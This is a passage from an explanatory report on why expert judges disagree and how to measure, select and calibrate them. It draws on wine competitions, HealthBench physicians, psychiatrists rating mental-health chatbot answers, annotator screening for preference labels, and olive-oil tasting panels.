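| Judges' leniency | 21.9 | Repeat error + 3 × reactions + 12 × leniency | (21.9 − 29.5) / 12 = −0.6, counted as 0 | 0% |
| Particular judges' reactions to particular wines | 29.5 | Repeat error + 3 × reactions | (29.5 − 18.5) / 3 = 3.7 | 14% |
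| Repeat error | 18.5 | Repeat error | 18.5 | 70% |

Each multiplier is the number of tastings in an average, which is 3 for one judge's average on one wine and 12 for a wine's or a judge's overall average. The estimate for leniency is slightly negative, which is impossible for a variance, so statisticians usually count it as zero. The judges' averages were no further apart than their reactions and errors alone would make them.

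Only about a sixth of the variance in this panel's scores came from the wine, and most of the variance was occasion noise. The panel is too small to estimate these shares precisely. Even if judges had no stable reactions to particular wines, a mean square for reactions this large would occur by chance about one time in six. If the wines did not differ, a mean square for wines as large as the one observed would occur about one time in ten.

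The split also indicates how to make scores more reliable. A single score has a reliability of 0.16. Averaging one score from each of four judges raises it to 0.43. Averaging four scores from the same judge is not much worse, at 0.34. If the shares for reactions and repeat error were swapped, averaging four scores from one judge would raise reliability to only 0.18.

A similar calculation for preference labels needs only two numbers. If experts repeat 83% of their own verdicts and two experts agree on 71% of pairs, with the sides randomised so that chance agreement is 50%, the corresponding kappas are 0.66 and 0.42. About 42% of the variance in the labels then comes from judgments that experts share, 24% (0.66 − 0.42) from each expert's own stable reactions, and 34% from experts' inconsistency with themselves.

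Raters must score the same item more than once, as the sentencing judges would have had to. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) sets out a decomposition of this kind for mental health ratings. Its error term is the difference between a rating and the same rater's average for that item. If each rater scores each item only once, that difference is always zero, so the rater's inconsistency can't be measured.

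In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators' repeated ratings never differed by more than a point, but agreement between annotators was much weaker. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. This suggests that the annotators had different but stable ideas of what makes two answers similar in meaning. This evidence is only suggestive, because two different people will also often be within a point of each other on a five-point scale.

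### Where physicians split

Borgohain and Mariathas similarly decomposed the variance in the HealthBench verdicts. Differences in physicians' leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and differences in how hard the criteria are to meet accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was residual, which they interpret as pattern noise plus occasion noise.

That overstates the noise, because the model has no term for the case being judged. If one answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another does not, physicians should give them different verdicts on the same criterion, but the model puts this real difference in the residual too.

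The agreement figures allow a rough correction to the 82% residual. For yes-or-no verdicts, a kappa of 0.38 means that two physicians judging the same case share about 38% of the variance. The criterion accounts for 16 points of that, which leaves about 22 for real differences between cases. The other 60 points of the residual are noise. Disagreement is therefore still the largest component, but by a smaller margin than the 82% suggests.

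What is in the 60%? HealthBench's creators blamed a long list of causes, including ambiguous criteria and conversations and differences in physicians' specialisation, risk tolerance and preferred style. Borgohain and Mariathas could test one of these with labels that a separate group of physicians had attached to some of the questions:

| Kind of question | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
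| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear phrasing multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06), while genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. Perhaps when the evidence is unsettled, physicians can agree that a good answer should say so. But if a question leaves out the patient's age or other drugs, each physician has to guess them, and an answer that suits a healthy 30-year-old may be dangerous for an 80-year-old.

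This finding gives developers something they can fix, since adding facts to a question is easier than settling a medical controversy. But the comparison did not adjust for the criteria physicians applied, which may have been more contentious for the vague questions. The labels also explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, partly because each label describes a whole question, and physicians may agree about one answer to it but not another.

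Little else predicted disagreement. Disagreement rates did not differ reliably between any two of the 26 medical specialties. Physicians did not seem to disagree less within their own specialty, though the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the questions they had graded. Removing the verdicts of seven unusually harsh or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Disputed cases were also hard to predict from the text. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, a statistical model using simple features such as word count would pick the disputed one 58% of the time, and models using the meaning of the text did no better than chance.

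No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can yet say how much of the remaining disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had earlier classed as atypical, a borderline diagnosis, and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent about borderline AI answers, much of the apparent difference of opinion between two physicians would also appear if one physician graded the same answer twice.

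### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, argue that experts disagree about AI answers on principle, and that averaging their labels hides this. They wrote 90 messages that someone with a mental health problem might send to a chatbot, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the person described it. For example, one message about drinking only hinted at an "elaborate" after-work routine, while another said hangovers were wrecking the writer's job. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message.

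Three certified psychiatrists with 4 to 13 years of clinical experience then rated all 360 answers. They first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, practising on other examples and discussing where their ratings differed. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each answer, and scored each answer on eight qualities from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Quality | ICC for one rater | Alpha | Average, rater A | Average, rater B | Average, rater C |
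|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
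| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |

An ICC below 0.40 is commonly classed as poor, and the ICC for every quality is well below that. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far scores were from the three psychiatrists' average for the same answer. The distance was largest for messages about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts (0.60 points each), followed by self-harm (0.57) and delusions (0.56), and smallest for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) (0.46). Seven of the ten most disputed answers were about suicide or self-harm. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Comparing one of the highest of ten topics with the lowest also makes a small p-value more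 likely.

Disagreement also depended on which model wrote the answer. The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries in GPT-5's answers, empathy in Grok-4's and the severity of harm in Claude's. A developer who has measured agreement on one model's answers should therefore measure it again for the next model.

In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described different priorities. For every answer, Rater A first asked, "could this hurt someone?" Rater B worried about safe but cold answers that would make a person close the chat and not try again. Rater C stressed that users come from many cultures and circumstances that a chatbot can't see. Rater C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional.

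Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent but incompatible clinical frameworks, and that the average of the three scores represents no rater's judgment. They doubt that more calibration would help, because it might produce conformity instead of better judgments. They also doubt that discussion could settle such disputes because, as rater B said, there is no objective test for a good response.

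### Are the frameworks really incompatible?

The case for incompatible frameworks rests heavily on the scores for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues note that when rater A gave a 4, rater C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. This is little evidence that the two saw the same answers in opposite ways, because rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%) overall.

The negative alpha is not good evidence of that either. Suppose one psychiatrist gives equal numbers of 3s, 4s and 5s, and a second always scores the same answers two points lower. The average squared difference between their scores is 4. For two scores drawn at random from the whole pool, it would be 3.33, so alpha is 1 − 4/3.33, or −0.20. That is almost exactly the figure for boundaries, yet these two psychiatrists rank the answers identically and would give the same preference labels.

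A rough calculation from the published averages and distances suggests that removing constant offsets like this, by subtracting each psychiatrist's average score, would raise the ICC for boundaries from 0.09 to between 0.25 and 0.3. For correctness it would rise only from 0.20 to about 0.24. The offsets therefore explain the most striking result but not the low agreement in general. Raters B and C had similar averages overall, yet they gave the same score only 31.5% of the time. Rater B's score was higher in 37.2% of cases and rater C's in 31.3%.

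Turning rater C's boundary scores into comparisons would recover little information, because two randomly chosen answers would both get a 2 about 85% of the time. If asked directly which answer handled boundaries better, rater C might say they were equal or might find a difference that didn't show up in the scores.

The wording of the scale may explain part of the disagreement. Level 2 for boundaries reads "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while level 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation to seek professional help when needed. An answer with no disclaimer that stays within its limits and recommends a doctor fits neither level. Rater C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer. Rater A told the interviewers that an answer sets appropriate boundaries if it doesn't claim to be therapy and suggests professional help.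 Two people with the same philosophy could reach these scores by interpreting an incomplete scale differently.

There seems to be a real difference of principle about whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI. But this is a rule about how the product should behave, so a developer can decide it once, after consulting clinicians and users, and then ask raters to apply it, instead of inferring it from the average of three people's scores.

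The harm ratings fit the proposed frameworks badly. The scale Jafari and colleagues gave the psychiatrists defines 5 as no foreseeable harm, yet they interpret rater C's high harm scores as a sign that this psychiatrist saw the most danger in the answers, in line with strict standards elsewhere. If rater C followed the scale, this psychiatrist considered the answers safer than the other two raters did, while finding them weaker on empathy and boundaries. A coherent outlook could still produce that combination, but it would differ from the one the paper describes.

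The study also could not rule out inconsistency as a cause. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how consistently each psychiatrist would rate the same answer. The interviews came after the ratings, so some of the explanations may be rationalisations. With only one psychiatrist per framework, the study also cannot separate the effect of the framework from that of the person. A better test would recruit several psychiatrists of each orientation, record their orientations before they start rating, and check whether those who share an orientation agree more with each other than with the rest.

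Rater B's interview suggests a simpler cause. The rater said that rating an answer meant imagining who would receive it, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The same problem seems to divide HealthBench's physicians. If the message had included the person's age, history and support at home, the psychiatrists might have agreed more without changing their principles.

### The same subject with a more detailed form

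Other clinicians have agreed well about chatbots' handling of suicide risk. Spring Health, a mental health company, developed a benchmark called VERA-MH to assess this and tested it on clinicians twice. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes the first trial, in which 15 clinicians rated 75 simulated conversations. In that trial, however, two clinicians' ratings of the same conversation differed 57% of the time. The developers blamed limited training and response options that were hard to tell apart.

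They then reduced the options from five to four, wrote a 30-item form listing specific chatbot behaviours, and trained and calibrated the raters. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports the second trial, in which three of six clinicians independently rated each of 90 new conversations on five aspects of safety. Alpha was 0.77. The three clinicians were not unanimous on about 25% of the ratings. The disagreement rate between two clinicians, which is a fairer comparison with the first trial, works out at about 17%.

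The form, the options, the training and the clinicians all changed at once, so it is unclear which change helped most. All six raters worked for Spring Health and may have shared its standards before they started. They also received feedback after every 30 conversations. Still, the fall from 57% to 17% makes it unlikely that clinicians' views on this subject are too far apart for better instructions to help. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), trained reviewers of answers to counselling prompts also reached kappas between 0.62 and 0.72, though these figures exclude one of the original seven reviewers.

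When Spring Health's clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" against "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The scoring rule makes such splits likely because the worst behaviour a rater marks determines the whole rating. Two clinicians can agree about nearly everything in a conversation, but if only one of them thinks the chatbot should have given a crisis number, their ratings end up at opposite ends of the scale. A developer who looks only at final ratings could mistake this disagreement over a single item for a difference in philosophy.

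These results do not refute Jafari and colleagues. Spring Health's clinicians, like the graders of factual checklists, applied rules that other people had written. Jafari's psychiatrists used much broader scales and had to decide more of the standard themselves. A detailed form is the right tool for a developer who wants a particular safety policy applied. A developer who wants to learn what psychiatrists consider good care should expect more disagreement and record it.

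### Finding the cause of a disagreement

The simplest checks use data that a labelling project already has, such as each judge's average score and how often each one calls a tie. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a more thorough method from educational testing, a Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity separately from the difficulty of each question. In its tests on ratings of written comments, raters' severity also varied with the question, so correcting only for general severity would have fixed only part of the problem.

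The developer can next read the written reasons for 50 disputed labels, which should make missing facts and different readings of the criterion fairly easy to spot. Blind repeats come last because they cost more. Disagreement can have several causes at once, so it makes sense to fix one, collect labels on new pairs and measure again.

| Cause | How it shows in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One judge is harsher than the others | Averages differ, but judges rank answers in the same order | Use comparisons, or subtract each judge's average |
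| Judges use ties differently | Many splits between a tie and a winner, few opposite verdicts | Define when to call a tie, and report ties separately |
| The criterion or scale is unclear | Splits concentrate on one criterion, or one judge gives nearly every answer the same score on it | Rewrite the criterion and add an example for each level |
| The question leaves out facts | Judges' reasons assume different users or circumstances | Add the facts, or have judges state their assumptions |
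| Judges weigh qualities differently | Judges agree on each quality but not on which answer is better overall | Ask about each quality separately and set the weights openly |
| One judge noticed something the others missed | The others change their verdict when they see that judge's reason | Share reasons after everyone has labelled alone, and keep the first labels |
| Judges are inconsistent | Judges often reverse their own verdicts on blind repeats | Collect more judgments per pair, and check workload and session length |
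| The answers are nearly equal | Splits are common on "slightly better" pairs and rare on "much better" ones | Accept a tie or an even split as the correct label |
| Professionals hold different views | Judges repeat their own verdicts, and the split persists after the wording and missing facts are fixed | Keep the full spread of labels, or set a policy if the dispute is about how the product should behave |

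## Selecting experts by performance

If some experts are much more reliable than others, a developer can get better labels by hiring the reliable ones. This works only if the developer can identify them in advance, and if people who do well on a test keep doing well afterwards.

### Credentials

Most projects start with the candidate's CV. For *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, NVIDIA generally required physicists and chemists to have a doctorate from one of the world's top 100 universities, and consultants to have spent two years at one of seven named firms or four years at another. GDPval's experts had at least 4 years' experience in their occupation and 14 on average. Patwardhan and colleagues also gave them a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Even so, two GDPval graders agreed only 71% of the time.

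NVIDIA's preference dataset allows a rough comparison between specialists and other annotators. Wang and colleagues required degrees from science annotators, work experience from code annotators and fluency from foreign-language annotators, and set a lower bar for general questions. Weighted kappa was 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general questions. They credit strict recruitment for part of this high agreement, yet the science and code specialists agreed with each other about as much as the generalists did. However, the questions differed between groups, and the heavy filtering of labels before kappa was calculated could have hidden a real gap.

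*DeepFact* (2026) describes a more direct test of credentialed people. PhD-level specialists checked claims in long research reports written by AI. Each specialist had proposed the questions, in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author, and then chose the three of six reports they felt most confident about. They knew they had to pass hidden test items to be paid in full. Even so, they got only 60.8% of the test items right. That figure measures accuracy on hard claims, not consistency.

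### Accreditation tests for wine judges

Hodgson and Cao (2014) propose a test for wine judges in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*. The test is based on the premise that an expert gives similar awards to glasses of the same wine. "Similar" can mean the same award or awards that are close together on the scale from No Award to Gold. For each definition, they calculate how likely a judge is to pass by chance.

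The definition of consistency makes a large difference. A judge who picks at random among No Award, Bronze, Silver and Gold gives three glasses of a wine the same award 6% of the time (4 of the 64 possible combinations), and gives them awards within two neighbouring categories 34% of the time (22 of 64). Over four wines in a row, this judge would almost never meet the strict definition, which requires identical awards, but would meet the looser one about 1.4% of the time.

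When Hodgson and Cao applied their test to results from a major competition, few judges passed, and many of those who failed had vast experience in the wine industry. They took this as a reason to doubt that experts can judge consistently in competitions. The result is weaker evidence that experience makes no difference, because if most judges are experienced and most judges fail, many experienced judges will fail even if experience helps somewhat. Comparing the pass rates of veterans and newcomers would be more informative.

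Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, had earlier suggested a simpler criterion, a weighted kappa of 0.7 between a judge's repeated scores. Fewer than 30% of the judges in his own data and in Gawel and Godden's would have qualified. The cut-off is a convention, and it is demanding. Weighted kappa calculated with squared distances is nearly equal to the ordinary correlation when a judge's average and spread stay about the same between rounds. Under these conditions, a cut-off of 0.7 is close to the average that Ashton reported for clinical psychologists, so about half of them might fail it.

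Both tests need repeated wines. Bodington (2021), in *Rate the Raters*, instead used correlations between the ratings that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines in an ordinary commercial competition. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly, but those of about 10% were indistinguishable from random numbers. This method needs no extra tastings because it uses scores that the competition already collects. However, it may not distinguish a judge with consistent but unusual taste from one who scores at random, and telling them apart requires blind repeats.

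### Consistency and discrimination

A judge can pass any test of pure consistency by giving every wine 85 points. Under the looser of the two definitions above, a judge who tossed a coin between Bronze and Silver would also pass every time. Kappa gives some protection against this. If a judge awards Silver to 90% of wines and Bronze to the rest without tasting them, the two rounds will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but chance agreement is also 82%, so kappa is 0. If a judge always awards Silver, kappa is undefined because the formula gives 0/0.

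Gawel and Godden looked for this problem among their 571 tasters. Most of the consistent tasters had given widely different scores to different wines, rather than keeping their scores within a narrow range.

A fuller profile shows what kind of judge someone is. Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, describe judges by their bias, discrimination and variation. One simple way to put these into a formula is

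score = judge's usual level + discrimination × quality + random error

A judge's bias is how far their scores usually fall above or below other judges' scores. Discrimination is how much the scores change when quality changes, and variation is the typical size of the random error in them. Bias cancels when the same judge compares two answers, so discrimination and variation matter most for preference labels.

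Suppose one judge has a discrimination of 1 and a typical error of 3.6 points, while another has a discrimination of 0.5 and a typical error of 3 points. The second judge would do better on a test of consistency because their repeated scores are closer together. But if two wines differ in quality by 4 points, the second judge scores them only 2 points apart on average. With normally distributed errors, the first judge prefers the better wine 78% of the time and the second only 68%.

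The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index combines discrimination and consistency in one number:

CWS = (mean square between items) / (mean square between repeats of the same item)

The numerator is large when the judge gives different items clearly different scores, and the denominator is large when the judge is inconsistent. For the State Fair judge whose twelve scores appeared earlier, the mean square between wines is 82.2 and the mean square between repeats is 22.0, so the index is 3.7. A judge who can't tell the wines apart usually has an index around 1, but with only twelve scores would reach 3.7 by chance about 6% of the time.

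The CWS index needs no answer key, so it is attractive for experts whose judgments nobody can check. It has done moderately well on tasks that have right answers. Its rank correlation with performance was 0.68 for 12 golfers putting and 0.46 for 20 students doing mental arithmetic. For the golfers, closeness to the group's average shot was a better guide to accuracy (0.89). But a group average is a good standard only if most of the group is aiming for the right thing. The index has a similar limitation because, like a plain repeat test, it gives a high score to an annotator who always prefers the longer answer.

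A developer can adapt the index to preference labels on a scale from −3 to +3 by treating each pair of answers as an item and reversing the label's sign when the answers swap sides. The index can't be calculated for an annotator who calls every pair a tie, because both of its mean squares are zero, even though the annotator's repeat rate is perfect.

### Do good judges stay good?

Selecting experts by performance is useful only if the differences between them last. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, use the term Random Expert Hypothesis for the idea that apparent differences in experts' performance come from random stresses rather than lasting properties of the experts. They point out that anyone who combines experts' judgments without regard to past performance is assuming this hypothesis.

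Hodgson's 2008 data seem to support the hypothesis. Among 26 judges who took part in successive years, consistency in one year had a correlation of −0.01 with consistency in the next. Hodgson told The Observer that judges who were consistent one year "were ordinary the next year" (reprinted in Improbable Research's *Judging and whining about the judging of wine*, 2013).

But with only 26 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.38, so the data do not exclude a moderate correlation. Each judge also tasted only four wines, three times each, so chance alone moves the estimate of a judge's typical error by about 27%. If the judges' true errors differed by about 15% and never changed, the expected correlation between years would be only 0.24, well inside the interval. If they differed by 25%, it would be 0.47, which is outside. Hodgson's result is therefore good evidence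 against large, lasting differences between these judges, but not against small ones.

The best judges in one year also normally look ordinary the next. The top 10% in any year average about 1.75 standard deviations better than the mean. With a correlation of 0.24 between years, they would average only about 0.4 standard deviations better a year later, and would be hard to tell from everyone else.

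Studies of online crowd workers have found much more stability. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) tracked people who described images and answered questions about them, and found that their accuracy changed very little over the whole time they worked on a task. Accuracy here meant how often a worker's votes matched the majority's. Each worker had completed over 100 tasks, which gives a far better estimate than a judge's scores for a dozen glasses of wine. The tasks were probably also easier, and some of the differences between workers may have come from effort, which could be more stable than fine judgment. An expert panel's stability may fall somewhere between that of the wine judges and the crowd workers, and a developer can find out only by testing the same experts again.

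### A test with ten repeated pairs

A developer might ask each candidate to judge ten pairs twice and hire those who give the same verdict at least eight times. Someone who guesses has a 50% chance of repeating each verdict and a 5.5% chance of passing. A good candidate who repeats 85% of verdicts would still fail 18% of the time.

The table adds a mediocre candidate, who repeats 65% of verdicts, and four other versions of the test.

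| Test | Guesser passes | 65% candidate passes | 85% candidate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pairs, pass mark 8 | 5.5% | 26% | 18% |
| The same, with a second try on new pairs for those who fail | 10.6% | 45% | 3% |
| Two rounds of 10 new pairs, candidates must pass both | 0.3% | 7% | 33% |
| 40 pairs, pass mark 32 | 0.01% | 3% | 14% |
| 40 pairs, pass mark 30 | 0.1% | 12% | 3% |

Adding a second round reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Giving candidates a second try lets more good ones pass but also admits nearly half of the mediocre ones, while requiring two passes rejects a third of the good ones. A longer test reduces both errors. With 40 pairs and the same 80% pass mark, far fewer mediocre candidates pass, but 14% of good ones still fail because the mark is close to their true rate of 85%. Lowering the mark to 30 correct answers reduces that failure rate to 3%, and the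 test still admits fewer than half as many mediocre candidates as the ten-pair test.

Few licensed physicians who apply are likely to be guessing, so screening out mediocre candidates matters more than screening out guessers. If 50 of 100 applicants repeat 85% of their verdicts, 40 repeat 65% and 10 guess, the ten-pair test passes about 52 applicants, 79% of them from the 85% group. The 40-pair test with a pass mark of 30 passes about 53, 91% of them from that group. At $100 per comparison, the repeats cost $1,000 per candidate in the short test and $4,000 in the long one.

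A high score on a short test is weak evidence that a candidate is good. If candidates' true repeat rates average 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best estimate of the true rate for a candidate who repeats 9 of 10 verdicts is about 81%. For one who repeats 90 of 100, it is about 86%. It may be cheaper to use a short test to reject only the worst candidates, hire the rest for a trial period, and collect blind repeats during their paid work.

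### Entry tests for AI annotators

AI projects already use tests of about this length, though they usually check candidates' answers against an answer key instead of the candidates' own earlier verdicts. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutor safety, required annotators to get at least eight of ten items right. All three PhD-level annotators passed, as did six of seven undergraduates and 24 of 33 crowd workers.

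Those figures do not show that the test selected the better workers. If all 33 crowd workers had been equally good, each with an 82% chance of getting any item right, about 24 would still have passed, and the other nine would have failed only by chance.

A longer test with a graded scale can do better. *SIQA* (2026), a study of scientific image quality, used 17 annotators who had suitable academic credentials and had also passed a test. They had to rate 30 images, and their ratings needed a rank correlation above 0.8 with scores that senior annotators had agreed on. By a rough calculation, this test would pass about one in eight people whose true correlation is 0.7 and fail about 3% of those whose true correlation is 0.9.

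Recruiters for expert projects also test skills other than judging. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) describes Mercor's process, which begins with a 30-to-45-minute interview. Strong candidates then do a paid one-to-two-hour assessment in which they write prompts and grading rubrics, and Mercor drops people who underperform later. The vendors that recruited experts for *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used skill assessments, interviews led by recruiters or by AI, and checks of past employers and seniority. These methods suit projects in which experts write tasks. A lawyer who writes an excellent rubric may still judge two memos inconsistently, so a project that buys preference labels should test candidates on labeling preferences.

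There is little evidence that stricter entry tests improve labels. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) reports trying several tests for people who label emotions in recorded speech. Reliability between annotators was 0.379 in the first pilot and 0.413 under the final procedure. A more complex test in between cut the pass rate to 23.5%, and its extra questions were dropped. Because the test items also changed, even the small gain in reliability may not have come from choosing better annotators.

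*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project, found that leaving out workers who agreed less often with the researchers did not help. That fits the HealthBench data, in which removing unusually harsh or lenient physicians barely changed the disagreement rate. If most disagreement comes from the items or from lapses that everyone has, removing a few people can't reduce it much.

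### Who writes the answer key

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes four checks that OpenAI used to screen annotators for InstructGPT. The researchers measured how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. They also graded answers that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers used soft cut-offs of 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but made the final choice subjectively.

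A mark of 75% may be close to the highest anyone could achieve. In the earlier summary project, researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, give or take 4 points, and annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time. If the InstructGPT comparisons were about as hard, some of OpenAI's own researchers might have scored below 75% against a colleague's answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the annotators who passed the InstructGPT screening agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, close to the 72% in the summary project's training data, though the tasks were different.

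Screening experts by their agreement with the developer also changes which opinions the panel holds. Suppose a profession is split evenly between two schools, and the developer shares one school's view on a disputed question. The entry test has ten items, two of which depend on that question, and the pass mark is eight. Members of both schools have a 90% chance of matching the developer's answer key on each of the other eight items. On each of the two disputed items, the chance is 90% for members of the developer's school and 10% for members of the other.

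| Disputed items in the test | Developer's school passes | Other school passes | Developer's school as a share of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 93% | 93% | 50% |
| 2 of 10 | 93% | 50% | 65% |
| 4 of 10 | 93% | 3% | 97% |

With four disputed items, two randomly chosen panel members belong to the same school 94% of the time, compared with 50% in the profession. This will raise the panel's agreement statistics, although no member has become more accurate or consistent. The reward model will then learn the developer's side of the dispute from labels that appear to come from the whole profession.

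This is not a problem if the labels are meant to extend the developer's own standards. *MENLO* (2025), a project on how natural AI answers sound in 47 languages, set a pass mark of 80% agreement with the researchers' own labels and retrained people who fell short. That makes sense for teaching shared guidelines, but it is a poor way to find out what native speakers think if their views differ from the researchers'.

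Coyne contrasts InstructGPT with an Anthropic project from the same year, which chose crowd workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. Anthropic banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter the rest by agreement. This left more room for independent opinions but also added noise. Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer publicly credits outside judges with decisions that it largely controlled. For example, a company would be doing this if it rejected every physician who disagreed with its engineers and then announced that physicians had approved its model.

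Selecting experts by consistency doesn't require an answer key, but it can still change the panel's opinions. In PluriHarms, dropping inconsistent annotators flipped nearly a fifth of the majority verdicts. A developer should therefore compare the labels of accepted and rejected annotators. The test is probably removing noise if the two groups differ mainly in how often they contradict themselves, but it is probably removing a point of view if they lean in different directions on the same kind of question.

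For a test of competence, several experts from outside the company should write the answer key independently, and only items on which nearly all of them agree should count towards the pass mark. The 60.8% figure in *DeepFact* is a reason not to rely on one specialist's answers. If the key is wrong on 10% of items with two possible answers, a perfect candidate will score only 90%. The developer can still include disputed items to learn which views its candidates hold and to make sure the panel includes both schools.

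## Training a panel and watching for drift

Reliable judges can still apply different standards. Two cardiologists can each pass a forty-pair entry test and still disagree about how serious a missing warning is. Calibration is the training of judges on shared examples to reduce these differences. The food industry has some of the most detailed calibration procedures, because food companies use panels of tasters much as they use laboratory equipment.

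### From candidate to trained taster

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes two standards for this work. The first, *Sensory analysis* (ISO 8586, 2023), covers selection and training. It defines an "expert" as someone whose knowledge or experience makes them competent to give an opinion, and an "expert sensory assessor" as someone who has demonstrated sensitivity, has considerable training and experience in tasting tests, and can make consistent, repeatable assessments. Most specialists who label AI answers have shown only that they meet the first definition.

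A panel leader first recruits people who are interested and available. ISO 8586 advises against using company staff who are too closely involved with the product, because they can bias the results. The leader then screens candidates for problems such as colour blindness or an inability to smell certain substances, and tests how well they describe what they perceive. Those who pass learn to detect a flavour, tell weak from strong versions of it, use a shared vocabulary and mark intensities on a scale. They practise on the product they will judge, and the leader checks their performance before they start work.

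The second standard, ISO 11132, *Sensory analysis* (2021), covers these checks. The panel leader looks at each taster's repeatability (consistency on the same product), discrimination (ability to tell products apart) and agreement with the rest of the panel, using either a special test session or scores from routine work. With routine scores, ISO warns against judging tasters on attributes for which the whole panel found no clear difference, because the products are probably alike in those attributes.

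Small tests can mislead here too. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2020), a draft of ISO 11132, suggests tasting each of three or four samples two or three times. It warns that with fewer than six assessments, a taster's correlation with the panel can reach 0.7 by chance.

### How olive-oil panels learn

Olive oil is a good example because tasting panels help decide the grade under which a producer can sell an oil. People complained that early panels' assessments did not match, and in 1992 the International Olive Council, an intergovernmental body, decided to revise the method so that panels would classify oils by whether they had defects. Tasters describe what they perceive, not whether they like it.

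The International Olive Council's *Guide for the selection, training and quality control* (2024) recommends starting with two or three times as many candidates as the panel needs. In the main test, a candidate sniffs a row of 12 glasses of one flavour, such as rancidity, usually diluted so that each glass is 1.5 times weaker than the one before. The candidate leaves the room, the leader takes out a glass and closes the gap, and the candidate has to put the glass back in the right place. The candidate does this with four glasses for each of four flavours.

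Anyone who misplaces a glass by more than three positions fails. Otherwise the leader adds the squares of the 16 errors and rejects candidates who score more than 34. A candidate who misplaces every glass by one position scores 16 and passes. Someone who can find the right part of the row but guesses within it has less than a 5% chance of passing.

The guide recommends about 40 hours of training. Tasters assess each oil alone, then discuss their difficulties with the leader until they use the words and the scale the same way. They compare their scores with those of reference oils, which the guide calls "absolutely necessary". Training a lawyer who charges $400 an hour for 40 hours would cost $16,000 before the first label. A lawyer already knows the law and may need fewer hours, but the 90 minutes the three psychiatrists spent on calibration looks short by comparison.

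A reference oil lets everyone on a panel smell the same defect at a known strength. Naturally defective oils vary, so researchers have also made reference oils by following a recipe. In *Inter laboratory validation of newly formulated reference* (2025), six panels certified such samples for the rancid and winey-vinegary defects, and 12 laboratories then evaluated them. Most of the tasters who gave an opinion found the samples appropriate, and the panels agreed satisfactorily on the strength of the main defect.

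### The median and the limit on spread

The International Olive Council's *Method for the organoleptic assessment of virgin olive oil* (2024) requires 8 to 12 tasters. They work in silence and mark the strength of each defect, and of fruitiness, bitterness and pungency, on a 10-centimetre line. The panel's score for each attribute is the median of the tasters' marks. An oil is extra virgin if its strongest defect has a median of 0 and its fruitiness has a median above 0. A fruity oil with a defect of up to 3.5 is virgin, and one with a defect above 3.5 and up to 6 is ordinary virgin. An oil with a defect above 6 is lampante, the lowest grade.

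The leader then checks whether the tasters agree closely enough. The statistic is the robust coefficient of variation:

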